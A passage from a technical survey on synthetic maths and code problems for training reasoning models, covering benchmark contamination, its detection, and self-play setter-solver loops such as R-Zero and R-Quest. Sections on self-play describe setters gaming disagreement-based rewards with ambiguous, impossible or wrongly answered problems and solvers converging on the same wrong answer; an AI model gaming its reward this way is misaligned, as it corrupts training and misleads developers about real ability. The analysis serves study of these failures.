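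| MagicBeanStalk | 58.3% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

MagicBeanStalk's gain over the untrained model fell from 8.3 points at a limit of 16,000 tokens to 1.0 at 24,000 and 1.5 at 32,000. Much of the gain at 16,000 therefore probably comes from learning to finish within the limit. Giving the untrained model another 8,000 tokens raised its score by more than the training did. Training on filtered existing problems lowered the scores at the two longer limits.

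MagicBeanStalk also helped on a harder set of 47 contest problems, raising the score from 1.5% to 12.5% with a limit of 16,000 tokens and from 16.2% to 27.1% with a limit of 32,000. It beat both filtered alternatives at each limit. Each gain is about 11 points, or about five problems.

Training another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the same problems raised its average from 72.4% to 77.9%, although the researchers had not selected the problems for this model. They ran it only once on each test problem and didn't train it on the other sets, so the result is less informative about the method.

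GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged the quality of 150 of the maths problems and their reference answers. They unanimously rejected 8.0%, and at least two of them approved 80.0%. Lu and colleagues emphasise the unanimous rejections, because a judge may fail to verify a correct answer to a hard problem. But judges can also approve a wrong answer, and the five teachers included earlier models from the same three companies.

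## Finding and removing overlap with test benchmarks

A synthetic problem that resembles a test problem can make training look more successful than it was, even if the synthetic problem is sound, correctly answered and well matched to the solver. *Contamination* is the presence in training data of test problems or of material that reveals them.

Suppose a model solves 60% of the test problems it hasn't seen, but it trained on a tenth of the test and solves 95% of those problems. Its score is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%. The extra 3.5 points are as large as many of the gains that developers report for synthetic problem sets. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, notes that developers also use the same tests to choose between saved versions of a model, so an inflated score can lead them to keep a worse one.

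### How test problems get in

Overlap arises most directly through the seeds. Developers who want variations on MATH or GSM8K problems normally take their seeds from the training set, as MetaMath's developers did. This is allowed, but the training and test sets contain the same kinds of problem, so a variation on a training problem can be very close to a test problem. Seeds from web forums are also risky, because people discuss test problems there. The close variant of a 2005 AIME problem that PromptCoT 2.0 produced may have arisen this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, also warns about public datasets that contain a benchmark's test set.

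A setter can also reproduce test problems it memorized in training. The model that generated *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a synthetic corpus of 159.6 million documents, repeated a few questions from GSM8K and MMLU word for word, though hardly any came from the test portions. The developers confirmed only 17 such documents, but their software looks for shared wording, so it could have missed memorized questions that the model reworded.

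Synthetic pipelines often reword text, which makes word-overlap checks much less informative. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) examined whether having models rephrase web pages adds to contamination. In the worst case, 0.057% of the documents shared ten consecutive words with a test item, which the paper calls negligible. But the figure counts only overlap whose wording survived the rephrasing.

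Finally, a developer can target a test without using any of its problems, for example by asking for contest problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as on the AIME. The generated problems may not match any test problem, but training on them still gives the model practice in the test's style, which can raise its score more than its general ability.

### Four degrees of similarity

Here is an invented test item with four possible training problems:

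| | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | A shop sells pens for 5 euros and notebooks for 8 euros. What is the largest whole number of euros that a customer cannot spend exactly? | 27 |
| Exact copy | The same text | 27 |
| Paraphrase | Pens cost 5 euros each and notebooks cost 8 euros each. Find the greatest whole-euro total that no combination of the two comes to. | 27 |
| Semantic duplicate | A band's songs last either 7 or 11 minutes. What is the longest whole number of minutes that a concert without breaks cannot last? | 59 |
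| Merely similar | A shop sells pens for 5 euros and notebooks for 8 euros. How much do 3 pens and 2 notebooks cost? | 31 |

A *semantic duplicate* differs in wording from a test item, but a model can learn from it how to solve that item. The shop and concert problems use the same rule. For two whole numbers a and b with no common factor greater than 1, the largest total that can't be made by adding copies of them is ab − a − b. This gives 40 − 13 = 27 for the shop and 77 − 18 = 59 for the concert, so a model that learns the rule from the concert problem can solve the test item. The last problem shares a whole sentence with the test item but needs only multiplication and addition, not this rule.

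### Comparing words, then meaning

The standard method looks for shared sequences of words, called *n-grams*:

1. Software puts all the text in a standard form, for example without capitals or punctuation.
2. It cuts each test item into overlapping runs of n words. The shop problem has 26 words, so it contains 19 runs of eight.
3. It stores these runs in an index and looks for them in every training document.
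4. The developer removes or inspects the documents that match.

This method is fast enough to run on an entire training corpus. *K2-Horizon* searched all its data for eight-token matches with 208 benchmarks, then removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in the reasoning data for SFT. *K2-Horizon* states that the search doesn't find paraphrased or translated items.

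In the example, a search for eight-word runs finds the exact copy, but it also flags the merely similar problem, which shares five such runs with the test item. Requiring a run of 13 words, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, avoids that false alarm. Neither setting finds the paraphrase or the concert problem.

An embedding search compares meaning instead, and it has the same weakness as in the search for near-duplicates inside a training set. It should find the paraphrase, but it may rate the second pens-and-notebooks problem closer to the test item than the concert problem is. It can also miss a translated problem unless the embedding model was trained on several languages.

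The third method uses embeddings only to draw up a shortlist. For each test item, software finds the k nearest training problems, and a strong language model then judges whether each one is too close. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, proposed this method after showing how badly word matching can fail. (This is a different team from the one that studied active and inactive labels.)

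"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" used a language model to paraphrase the items of three tests, retrying until overlap software no longer detected them, and trained models on the paraphrases. Llama 2 13B rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. These models were trained on a paraphrase of every test item, so the gains are close to a worst case for undetected overlap.

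Their detector also found accidental overlap in existing datasets. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5, contained reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems.

NVIDIA now uses a similar procedure for its post-training data, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. Software first reduces each training sample to its problem statement and strips out repeated template text. It then shortlists possible benchmark matches by shared words and embeddings. A judge model sorts each pair into one of six classes: direct copy, paraphrase, leaked answer, leaked method, similar style or no contamination. NVIDIA removes a sample if the judge finds severe contamination.

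To test the procedure, they made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA Diamond and tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer terminal. Some versions had typing errors, while others were translated or made more abstract. The judge flagged 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions and 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks, and wrongly flagged one of a similar number of unrelated problems.

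In the real data, the procedure removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09%. Those samples matched 1,808 test questions, which is 6.0% of all the questions in the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked. The percentage of test questions affected can therefore be much higher than the percentage of training data contaminated.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) conducted the most thorough search for semantic duplicates so far, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call training on such duplicates *soft contamination*. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data, and searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

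They looked for duplicates of test items from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python tasks), Codeforces problems, ZebraLogic, and the murder mysteries in MuSR. For MBPP and Codeforces, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training items most similar to each test item. Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets per test item, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash flagged.

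For example, one match paired an MBPP task that asks for the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any unbroken stretch of a binary string with a training task that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 counts as −1, the two tasks are the same.

All the MBPP problems and 75.9% of the Codeforces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their nearest match, so checking only the nearest match would have missed most of the problems with duplicates. In 63% of the confirmed Codeforces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements were different but the algorithm was identical.

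The researchers then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found:

| Method | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

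No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The comparison somewhat understates how well word matching works, because the Olmo team had already cleaned the data and the copies that were easiest to detect were probably gone. It is still a fair measure of what such cleaning leaves behind.

The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data mistakenly included exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles, including at least 70% of those with grids of 4 × 4 or larger. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, an increase that Spiesberger and colleagues attribute to training on the test puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the data.

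### What the duplicates did to scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related control benchmark for each: True Detective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP.

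| Benchmark | Training | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
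| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 22 points on mysteries whose duplicates it had never seen, while its control score hardly changed. The researchers call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to a related benchmark.

The other results are less clear. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and puzzles with reordered clues, new categories and new wording lowered the score to about 28%. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by almost 12 points, so the model had learned something that carried over.

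A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers estimated from their search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by writing four semantic duplicates for each of 125 mysteries and putting these 500 duplicates into a set of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained on clean data.

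This is strong evidence that the effect exists, but not that every benchmark is inflated by 10 points. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are elementary and common, while the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. In Olmo's case, the two versions were level after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean version getting worse.

The controls are also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have changed its score. ARC-Challenge doesn't test logic puzzles. The study also includes no competition maths, the main use of synthetic problems, so the size of the effect on the AIME is unknown.

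The gain on the unseen half of the mysteries may come from practising the type of problem, because the duplicates of the other half were new mysteries of the same kind. If so, removing every duplicate of every test item would not prevent it. The researchers found that training on the non-duplicate corpus items most similar to the test items didn't help, but Olmo's data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, so those items were poor practice for the test.

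When developers discover leaked test items after training, a common fix is to drop them and score the model on the rest. On MuSR, the score on the remaining items would have been inflated just as much.

### Looking for traces in a trained model

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for contamination in the model itself. One way is to give a model the beginning of a test problem and ask it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems this way. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each question.

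Given the same share of each problem, the model completed the text of 6 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME but none from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. It completed none of the 100 problems in the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench and answered 2% of them correctly. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which reports these tests, suggests that the model's pre-training data included web pages with the older problems and their solutions.

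The length of the opening matters because the last few words of a problem are presumably sometimes easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each problem, the model completed five from the 2025 AIME, and Llama 3.1 8B completed three. Failing to complete a problem doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either, because a model trained on paraphrases or semantic duplicates wouldn't necessarily have memorized the original wording.

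These results matter for synthetic problems in two ways. If the solver has already memorized MATH-500, a higher score after training may partly reflect better recall, even if the new problems contain no test problems. A model that has memorized the benchmark may also reproduce test problems when it is used to write the training set.

Other detectors look for signs such as unusually high confidence on test questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten of them on deliberately contaminated models. Adding half the questions from six tests, with solutions, to one model's SFT data raised its average score by 8.8 points. Some detectors could initially distinguish those questions from the other half fairly well, but they became less reliable after reinforcement learning, although much of the score inflation remained.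 When the contamination came in the final stage of training a strong reasoning model, most detectors did little better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues found that a contaminated model also became more confident on similar questions it had not seen, which leaves a smaller difference between seen and unseen questions for a detector to find. This resembles the MuSR result, where scores rose equally on both halves. A clean result from such a detector is therefore only weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated, and a developer's records of the training data are much better evidence.

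### When overlap is legitimate practice

Some semantic duplicates are acceptable. The rule ab − a − b appears in many books on contest maths, and a student who learns it there and uses it in an exam hasn't cheated. A filter that removed every problem whose method appears in some test would remove much of school mathematics.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection, that developers may not need models that handle unfamiliar tasks if they can cover all the common ones in training. If a customer needs grid puzzles solved, a model that has practised thousands of them is a good product. The MBPP result gives this view some support, since training on semantic duplicates also improved HumanEval scores, while training on exact copies did not.

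They reply that developers should then say so, because a test score is normally taken to measure performance on problems the model has not trained on. They also doubt that filling in the gaps between familiar examples, even when a model does it well, amounts to handling new kinds of problem. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish competence at an exam from the ability that remains on genuinely unseen tasks.

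Whether overlap is a problem depends largely on what the developer claims. A developer who says that a set full of AIME imitations raises AIME scores may be right, but claiming that it improves mathematical reasoning requires gains on tests the set doesn't imitate. It also depends on how the developer obtained the problems. Practice problems chosen without reference to the test items are easy to defend, even if some overlap with them. Variations on the test items are harder to defend, because their number and closeness depend on the test.

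### A workable procedure

1. **Choose the tests before generating anything.** Keep their items out of the seeds, the setter's examples and the instructions. Record which seed each synthetic problem came from, so that a match can lead to other problems from the same seed.
2. **Search for shared words.** Use runs of 8 to 13 words and read a sample of the matches. QVAC Genesis III's developers inspected 190 apparent matches with one reading test and found that all were false alarms.
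3. **Search by meaning.** Retrieve about 100 of the nearest training problems for each test item, since the nearest few may not include the duplicate. A second search that includes the written solutions may find problems with different stories and the same method.
4. **Have a model judge the shortlist.** The instructions should ask whether learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test item, which SAND-Math's did not. For large sets, a smaller model can learn the task. One that Spiesberger and colleagues trained found 84% of the Codeforces pairs labelled as duplicates in a held-out sample, and 97% of the pairs it flagged had that label.
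5. **Measure the judge.** Plant paraphrases, translations and problems with a new story and new numbers, along with harmless lookalikes, and report how many of each it flags.
6. **Add a control test.** It should cover the same subject in a different style, and the model should score well above chance on it before training. A gain on the main test alone suggests practice in its style.
7. **Test on newer problems.** Fix the data and the models first, then use problems that people wrote afterwards.

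The last step gives the best protection against memorised answers, but the test must be published after the training data of every model in the pipeline ends. If a solver's training data ends in 2024, it doesn't include the 2025 AIME. But if a teacher model from 2026 then writes the solver's training problems, it could pass on problems from that AIME, which may be in the teacher's own training data.

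*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiveAoPSBench, a test designed to limit overlap with training data. Its software collects recent problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and removes those that share eight consecutive words with common training sets. Two models rewrite each solution, and the software drops the problem if their final answers differ. The first version has 3,863 problems from January to August 2024.

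Every model tested did worse on problems from 2024 than on those from 2023, with declines of 2.4% to 23.6%. Contamination of the older problems is a likely cause, though the newer ones may also have been harder. A recent post can also contain an old problem. Of the problems posted between May and August 2024, 6.9% shared ten consecutive words with the NuminaMath training set, compared with 13.2% of those from early 2023. Rephrased old problems can pass both the date filter and the word-overlap filter.

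Automatic collection also introduces wrong answers. Graduate students checked a tenth of the test and marked 92% of the answers as correct, 5% as wrong and 3% as having no definite answer. The 2024 problems are no longer new to models trained in 2026, so only later editions can test those models on unseen problems.

MathArena tests models on maths contests soon after they take place. This avoids some of these difficulties because contest organisers write new problems and check the answers. But a single contest gives only a rough score, and a fixed collection of problems becomes less reliable over time. For example, NVIDIA reports Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on MathArena's Apex-Shortlist, a set of hard contest problems, but the training data for later models may include that set.

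Even on a new contest, a model may score well because it was trained on problems in the same style, since the AIME changes little from year to year. A developer who generated thousands of AIME-style problems for training would therefore still need the control test, for example a contest that asks for proofs.

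## Letting a model set and solve its own problems over many rounds

Most of the problem sets described so far stay fixed while a solver trains on them. In self-play, the setter also trains and keeps writing new problems for the solver's current level. The purest versions use no seed problems, human answers or stronger model, so another round needs only computing time. But each round trains on what the previous one produced, so faults in the problems or answers can grow.

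### The loop in R-Zero

Later projects mostly compare themselves with R-Zero, a system from Tencent. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one base model, used one as the setter and the other as the solver, and trained them in turn. (This is a different team from the one that tested marking programs.) Each round has three steps:

1. **Train the setter.** The solver stays fixed. The setter receives the same short prompt every time, which asks for a new contest problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the setter earns most when half of those answers agree.
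2. **Build a training set.** The setter writes 8,000 problems and the solver again answers each one ten times. The software keeps a problem if the most common answer appears three to seven times, and stores that answer as the majority-vote label.
3. **Train the solver.** The setter stays fixed. GRPO rewards the solver's rollouts when they match the stored labels.

If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the setter's reward is

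$$r = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 2\,\lvert p - \tfrac{1}{2}\rvert - c\bigr),$$

where c is a penalty for repetition. Ignoring c, a problem on which five answers agree earns 1, one on which eight agree earns 0.4, and one on which all ten agree earns nothing. To calculate c, software groups the problems in a batch by wording, using a score called BLEU that counts shared runs of words. A problem whose group makes up a tenth of the batch loses 0.1.

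Huang and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds on three sizes of Qwen3 and averaged the scores on seven maths tests:

| Parameters | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, and the larger models start to decline later. According to the project page for *R-Zero*, problems from an untrained setter raised the 4-billion-parameter model only to 44.4%, so training the setter accounts for about 3.7 points of the first-round gain. By the end, the model had improved by 11 points on MATH but not at all on the 2025 AIME.

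This is a good result for a system that uses no human-written problems. Training the same model on existing labelled problems gave 49.0%, about the same as R-Zero's best round. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems gave 51.3%.

The labels got worse as the loop continued. In round one, 79% of the majority-vote labels matched GPT-4o's answers, compared with 69% in round two and 63% in round three. A second check with Gemini as the judge gave 71%, 56% and 49% for the same rounds and 42% for round four. Voting becomes less reliable on harder problems, so some decline is likely whenever the setter makes problems harder.

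Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain the falling scores. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were right. The researchers suspect that training only on self-generated material also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases.

They also tried using a single model for both roles. Its labels were less accurate from the start than those from separate copies, falling from 63% in round one to 33% in round three, and its score peaked after the first round. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Using separate copies helped, although both came from the same base model.

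### Taking the answers from running code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; not the PromptCoT team) appeared three months before R-Zero and doesn't need voting. It had one model write small Python programs and solve puzzles about them. Each puzzle leaves out one of three parts: the program, its input or its output.

Suppose the program takes a list of numbers, drops the odd ones and adds up the squares of the rest, and the input is 3, 4, 7, 6. Python runs it and returns 16 + 36 = 52. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 52, or write the program after seeing examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer in each case, and when the task is to find an input, it can accept one that differs from the setter's, such as 4, 6.

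The setter's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, except that a puzzle the solver never solves gets 0. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight gets 0.125. The setter's prompt also includes some of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

Two 7-billion-parameter models trained with Absolute Zero practised only on code, but their average scores across maths tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. In Huang and colleagues' comparison at 4 billion parameters, Absolute Zero scored about three points below R-Zero on maths, but R-Zero had the advantage of practising on maths problems. Absolute Zero forgoes that practice so that its answers don't depend on a model's judgement.

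### How an impossible problem earns a reward

R-Zero's reward measures disagreement among the solver's answers, which can also come from a flawed problem rather than a hard one. The earlier question about the area of a rectangle with perimeter 20 has no single answer. If five of the solver's ten answers are 25, three are 24 and two are 21, then p is 0.5 and the setter receives the full reward of 1. A sound problem on which eight of the ten answers agree earns only 0.4.

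GRPO then makes such questions more common. Suppose the setter writes four problems that earn rewards of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the rectangle question is the one that earned 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the rectangle question has an advantage of +1.67 and the three sound problems have negative advantages. Even if the setter writes ambiguous questions only occasionally and by accident, training reinforces them.

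The rectangle question also passes the filter, because five matching answers fall within the range of three to seven. Its label becomes 25, and training then rewards the solver for assuming that the rectangle is a square.

Rewarding the setter for a low pass rate is even easier to exploit if nobody checks the reference answer. The setter can write an ordinary problem with a wrong answer attached, and the solver's correct attempts will all count as failures. Absolute Zero gives the setter no reward for a puzzle the solver never gets right, which blocks the simplest form of this exploit, but its main protection is that Python computes the answer.

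### What went wrong with R-Zero's problems

In *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues, a team that included R-Zero's first author, measured how common faulty problems become over successive rounds. They ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and sampled 200 problems from each of the first five rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judged a problem valid if it was self-contained, solvable and had an answer that a program could check. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

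The agreement filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the round-five problems that passed it were valid. The two percentages imply that a faulty problem was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. Many faulty problems produce the moderate disagreement that the filter selects, while sound problems that the solver answers consistently are discarded. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to raise the share of valid problems, because it also removes problems with very low agreement, which are often ambiguous.

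R-Zero still did better with the filter than without it. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the maths average fell from 49.1% to 47.4%, and a general reasoning average fell by more than four points. The filter apparently helps enough with difficulty to make up for some of the harm.

Li and colleagues later classified 1,317 faulty problems from R-Zero's training sets. The most common faults were contradictions (28.9%), having no solution (27.5%), ambiguous wording (23.9%) and missing information (13.7%). Only 5.5% were badly formed, so a check for clean language would have caught few of them.

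To test whether the faults affected training, Li and colleagues took 1,273 problems, 766 valid and 507 faulty. They trained one solver on the original set and another on a version in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the faulty problems, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two solvers improved similarly at first, but the one trained on the original problems finished at 46.5%, barely above the untrained model's 46.2%, while the one trained on the repaired set reached 49.9%.

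This is good evidence that faulty problems cause some of the damage. The size of the effect is less certain because a much stronger model rewrote two fifths of the repaired set, and the new problems may have been better training data in other ways.

The problems also became repetitive. GPT-5.6-Sol sorted 200 filtered problems from round five by mathematical set-up and task, and the three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. The five largest made up 69%, up from 17% in round one.

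R-Zero's repetition penalty did not detect this because it compares wording. It split the largest type of problem into 22 groups. If a type fills 30% of a batch and the software puts it all in one group, each of its problems loses 0.30. If the software splits it into 22 equal groups, each problem loses only 0.014. The setter can therefore repeat one exercise with new names and numbers with almost no penalty.

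### What happens when faulty tasks get in

R-Zero changes its problems, labels and rewards together, so it is hard to tell from its scores which one causes the decline. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two of these in a simpler setting based on Absolute Zero, where the solver predicts the output of a Python program. A check admits a program to the training set only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice.

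The researchers varied the rewards with and without this check. They based the solver's reward on either the true output or agreement, the share of its 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The setter received a higher reward when the solver failed, judged against either the true output or the setter's own claimed answer. The untrained model was correct about 14% of the time.

| Setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy with the check | Accuracy without it |
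|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Its own claimed answer | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Its own claimed answer | True output | – | 0.6% |

The solver learned with the check in place, even when its reward did not use true outputs at all. Every run without the check collapsed, including the one where both rewards used true outputs.

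The collapse can happen in two ways. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum reward by giving the same wrong answer every time, and faulty tasks make this easier. A solver rewarded for true outputs gets useless feedback once the training set fills with programs whose output changes from run to run, for example because they print a set in no fixed order. Pu and colleagues confirmed this with a small artificial language in which every program gives one definite output. Without the check, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy in this language, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

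Surprisingly, solvers rewarded for agreement without a check collapsed sooner when the setter's reward was improved by using true outputs. Pu and colleagues think that a setter rewarded this way writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge faster, whether right or wrong.

When they let 5% of failed programs pass the check, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy jumped from 0.16 to 0.44 during training. The solver's accuracy on separate test problems collapsed only when the share reached 40%, and its average over several kinds of test stayed near the starting level even longer. A developer who watches only test scores would therefore notice the problem late.

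In these experiments, checking tasks before training worked better than adjusting the reward afterwards. However, the check of running a program twice takes little compute and can't be used on a maths problem written in words.

### Paying the setter only for checked problems

VHG, the system that provided the earlier integral example, adds a verifier between the setter and its reward. The setter writes both a problem x and its answer y. Lai and colleagues give it

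$$r(x,y) = V(x,y)\,\bigl(1 - \text{solver's pass rate}\bigr),$$

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the problem and answer, and 0 if it rejects them. An accepted problem that the solver gets right once in ten attempts earns 0.9. A rejected one earns nothing, however often the solver fails. Unlike in Absolute Zero, a problem that the solver never gets right earns the full reward of 1, since the verifier has already accepted its answer.

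For integrals, the verifier is algebra software that checks the answer by differentiating it. The setter first learned to write valid problems and then harder ones. The share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2% in the first 50 training steps, while the solver's pass rate on valid problems rose from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% of the problems were valid and the pass rate had fallen to 17.6%.

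In ordinary maths, no software can do this job. Lai and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 as the verifier while training the setter, and GPT-5.4 checked the problems before they reached the solver. They ran this version for one round and the integral version for three, both starting from Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | Integrals, competition | Integrals, qualifier | Integrals, textbook and online | General maths |
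|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% | 56.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 67.6% |
| R-Zero, best round | 30.7% | 62.8% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
| VHG | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 69.0% |

With an exact checker, VHG does far better than both R-Zero and ordinary GRPO. R-Zero did worse than ordinary GRPO, which uses no self-play. With a model as the judge, VHG's lead over ordinary GRPO shrinks to 1.4 points, so most of its 12-point gain in general maths doesn't depend on the setter. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is 0.9 to 1.9 points, but it doesn't include variation between training runs.

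Even with the exact checker, later rounds added little. The average score over all integral problems rose by 20.0 points in the first round, 2.9 in the second and 0.8 in the third. R-Zero's scores, by contrast, stalled after the second round.

The comparison can't show how much the verifier contributes because VHG, unlike R-Zero, also uses seed problems, adds other training data, and first fine-tunes the setter on examples from a DeepSeek model. Lai and colleagues note that they compare complete systems. They also warn that a model used as a judge can accept subtle errors and underspecified problems, which a setter could learn to exploit.

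### Teaching the solver to reject problems

Li and colleagues' own fix, R-Quest, has the solver judge whether each problem is valid. Before self-play starts, they train it on 1,943 problems from R-Zero's rounds that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled as valid or invalid, with reference answers for the valid ones. The solver must either answer the problem or return INVALID. A correct answer or a correct rejection earns a reward of 1, and rejecting a valid problem brings a penalty of 0.5, which discourages the solver from rejecting everything that looks difficult.

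During self-play, the solver first judges each new problem nine times. Let u be the share of those responses that return INVALID. If the problem passes, the solver answers it ten more times, and s is the share that gives the most common answer. The setter's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} - u & \text{if } u > \tfrac{1}{2},\\[2pt] n \cdot \min(s,\, 1-s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

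where n is 1 if the problem is new and 0 if it repeats another.

If six of nine responses reject the rectangle question, the setter receives 0.5 − 0.67 = −0.17. If only four reject it, the question passes, and a five-to-five split then earns the maximum reward of 0.5. The protection is therefore limited by the solver's judgement.

To set n, a frozen copy of the base model compares the problem with eight others chosen at random from the same batch. If any of them match, n is zero. A problem whose type makes up 10% of the batch has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of matching none of the eight, and one whose type makes up 30% has a 6% chance.

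Li and colleagues ran R-Zero and R-Quest for ten rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. R-Zero peaked at 49.1% in round three and then fell well below the untrained model's 46.2%. R-Quest scored above R-Zero's peak in every round.

| In round ten | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Average on seven maths tests | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Majority answers confirmed as right, among valid problems | 2.1% | 54.7% |

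In round ten, 49.0% of R-Zero's problems were valid, while R-Quest's share stayed between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four onward. But R-Quest's majority answer was wrong or unconfirmed for nearly half of its valid problems, so its stable scores don't show that its labels were reliable. The check tests whether a problem has an answer but doesn't help the solver find it.

The solver also became quite strict. On 297 held-out problems, its final version caught 86% of the invalid ones. Its average accuracy across the two classes was 72.9%, which implies that it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. A strict judge keeps most invalid problems out of the training set, but the setter may lose rewards for valid problems that merely look odd.

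The validity and novelty checks both seem to help. Over the first five rounds, the best score was 51.6% for the full system, 51.0% without the novelty check and 50.3% without the validity check. In the ten-round test, removing the validity check led to a late collapse, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline. With a frozen judge, the best score was 49.9%, slightly lower than with no validity check, so the judge also has to keep learning.

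With a stricter novelty check, which used 16 comparisons per problem instead of eight, the five largest problem types made up a smaller share of the training set, but maths scores were lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar exercises along with the repetition.

GPT-5.6-Sol both labelled the starting data and measured validity afterwards, so the high validity figures partly reflect the solver learning that model's standard. The test scores don't have this weakness, and the 17-point gap is too large to dismiss, but much of it comes from R-Zero's collapse. Stopping R-Zero at its best round would reduce the gap to 2.8 points.

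### Comparing methods instead of wording

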